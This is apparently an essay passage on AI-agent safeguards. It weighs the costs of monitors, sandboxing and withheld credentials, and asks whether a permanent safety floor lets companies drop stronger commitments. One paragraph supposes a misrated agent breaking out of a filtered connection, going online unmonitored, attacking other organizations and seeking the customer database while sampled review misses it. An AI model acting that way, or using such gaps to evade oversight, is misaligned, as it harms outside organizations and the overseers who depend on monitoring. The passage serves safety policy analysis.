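| Installing software | From an approved list, through a filtered connection | Staff copy packages in; the agent has no connection | Same, on a computer with no network hardware |
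| Monitoring | Staff check a sample of sessions the next day | A live monitor can block commands | Same, with a person on duty overnight |

The safeguards in the first four rows are permanent because they guard against harms that any model could cause, or because they cost little. Suppose ordinary mistakes with the database login would cost the company an average of $10,000 a month, and withholding the login from the agent prevents 90% of that loss but costs $3,000 a month in bugs the agent can't reproduce. The company then avoids $9,000 in losses for $3,000 each month, whatever the agent's capability level.

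Suppose an agent able to break into networks would cause an expected loss of $2 million a month. The live monitor costs $20,000 a month and prevents 60% of that loss, so it is worth running if the chance that the agent has this ability is above about 1.7%. At the low level, the company might put the chance that it missed the ability at 0.2%. The monitor would then prevent only $2,400 of expected loss a month, so the company leaves it off. At the uncertain level, where the chance is 10%, the monitor would prevent $120,000, so the company turns it on. Having a person on duty overnight costs another $40,000 a month and prevents another 5% of the loss. This is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40%, so the company waits for the high level.

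Every new model starts at the uncertain level and moves to a lower level only when good evidence shows it belongs there. During the model's first 14 days, the company learns how it behaves on practice projects where mistakes don't matter.

If the evaluators are wrong and a model rated low can find a flaw in the filtered connection, it might get online with no live monitor watching. It could then attack other organizations or look for another route to the customer database. The company would not see this until somebody checked a sample of the sessions, and only if the sample included the right one. But the agent would still have no database login of its own, and the backups would survive. These permanent safeguards reduce the harm that the evaluators' mistake does to the company, but they protect other organizations much less.

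### Do permanent safeguards burden harmless models?

OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% to computing costs, which eWeek calls a "hidden operational tax". At that rate, a developer that spends $50 million a month on the monitored work would pay another $10 million a month. In the first example above, that is justified only if *q* exceeds 2.5%. Small developers would pay the same percentage, but they would also have to build the monitoring system, and that cost does not shrink with the size of the company.

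This is a good reason not to make burdensome safeguards permanent, but a weak objection to having permanent safeguards at all. Limiting permissions adds almost no burden for a system that needs few. A program that only corrects spelling, for example, has no payments to cap and no database to back up. The burden falls mainly on agents with wide access, which can do damage even if they score low on every dangerous-capability test.

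A permanent safeguard can turn out to be useless or cost far more than expected, so the company should periodically review the safeguard's costs and how many tasks it wrongly blocks, as OpenAI did when it tuned its monitor for long-running models. "Permanent" has to mean that the company can't switch the safeguard off because of a model's evaluation results, but may still improve or replace it.

### Does a floor become an excuse to drop thresholds?

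One risk of permanent safeguards is that a company with respectable ones could argue that it no longer needs to promise anything about more capable models. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it kept its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons, and keeping them made the withdrawal easier to defend.

It would be wrong, because the floor in the coding example covers only what an agent does inside the company's systems, not dangerous answers or stolen weights. A policy can make this harder to overlook by listing the harms its floor doesn't cover and setting a threshold for each. It can also require that the safeguards at a threshold add to the floor, so that a company can't meet the higher requirement with protections it already had.

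Legislators face the same problem when a national minimum replaces stricter local rules. Amodei argues that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points but notes that liability isn't enough on its own. Under such rules, a company that met only the legal minimum could still have to pay for a disaster that stronger safeguards would have prevented, at least up to what it could afford.
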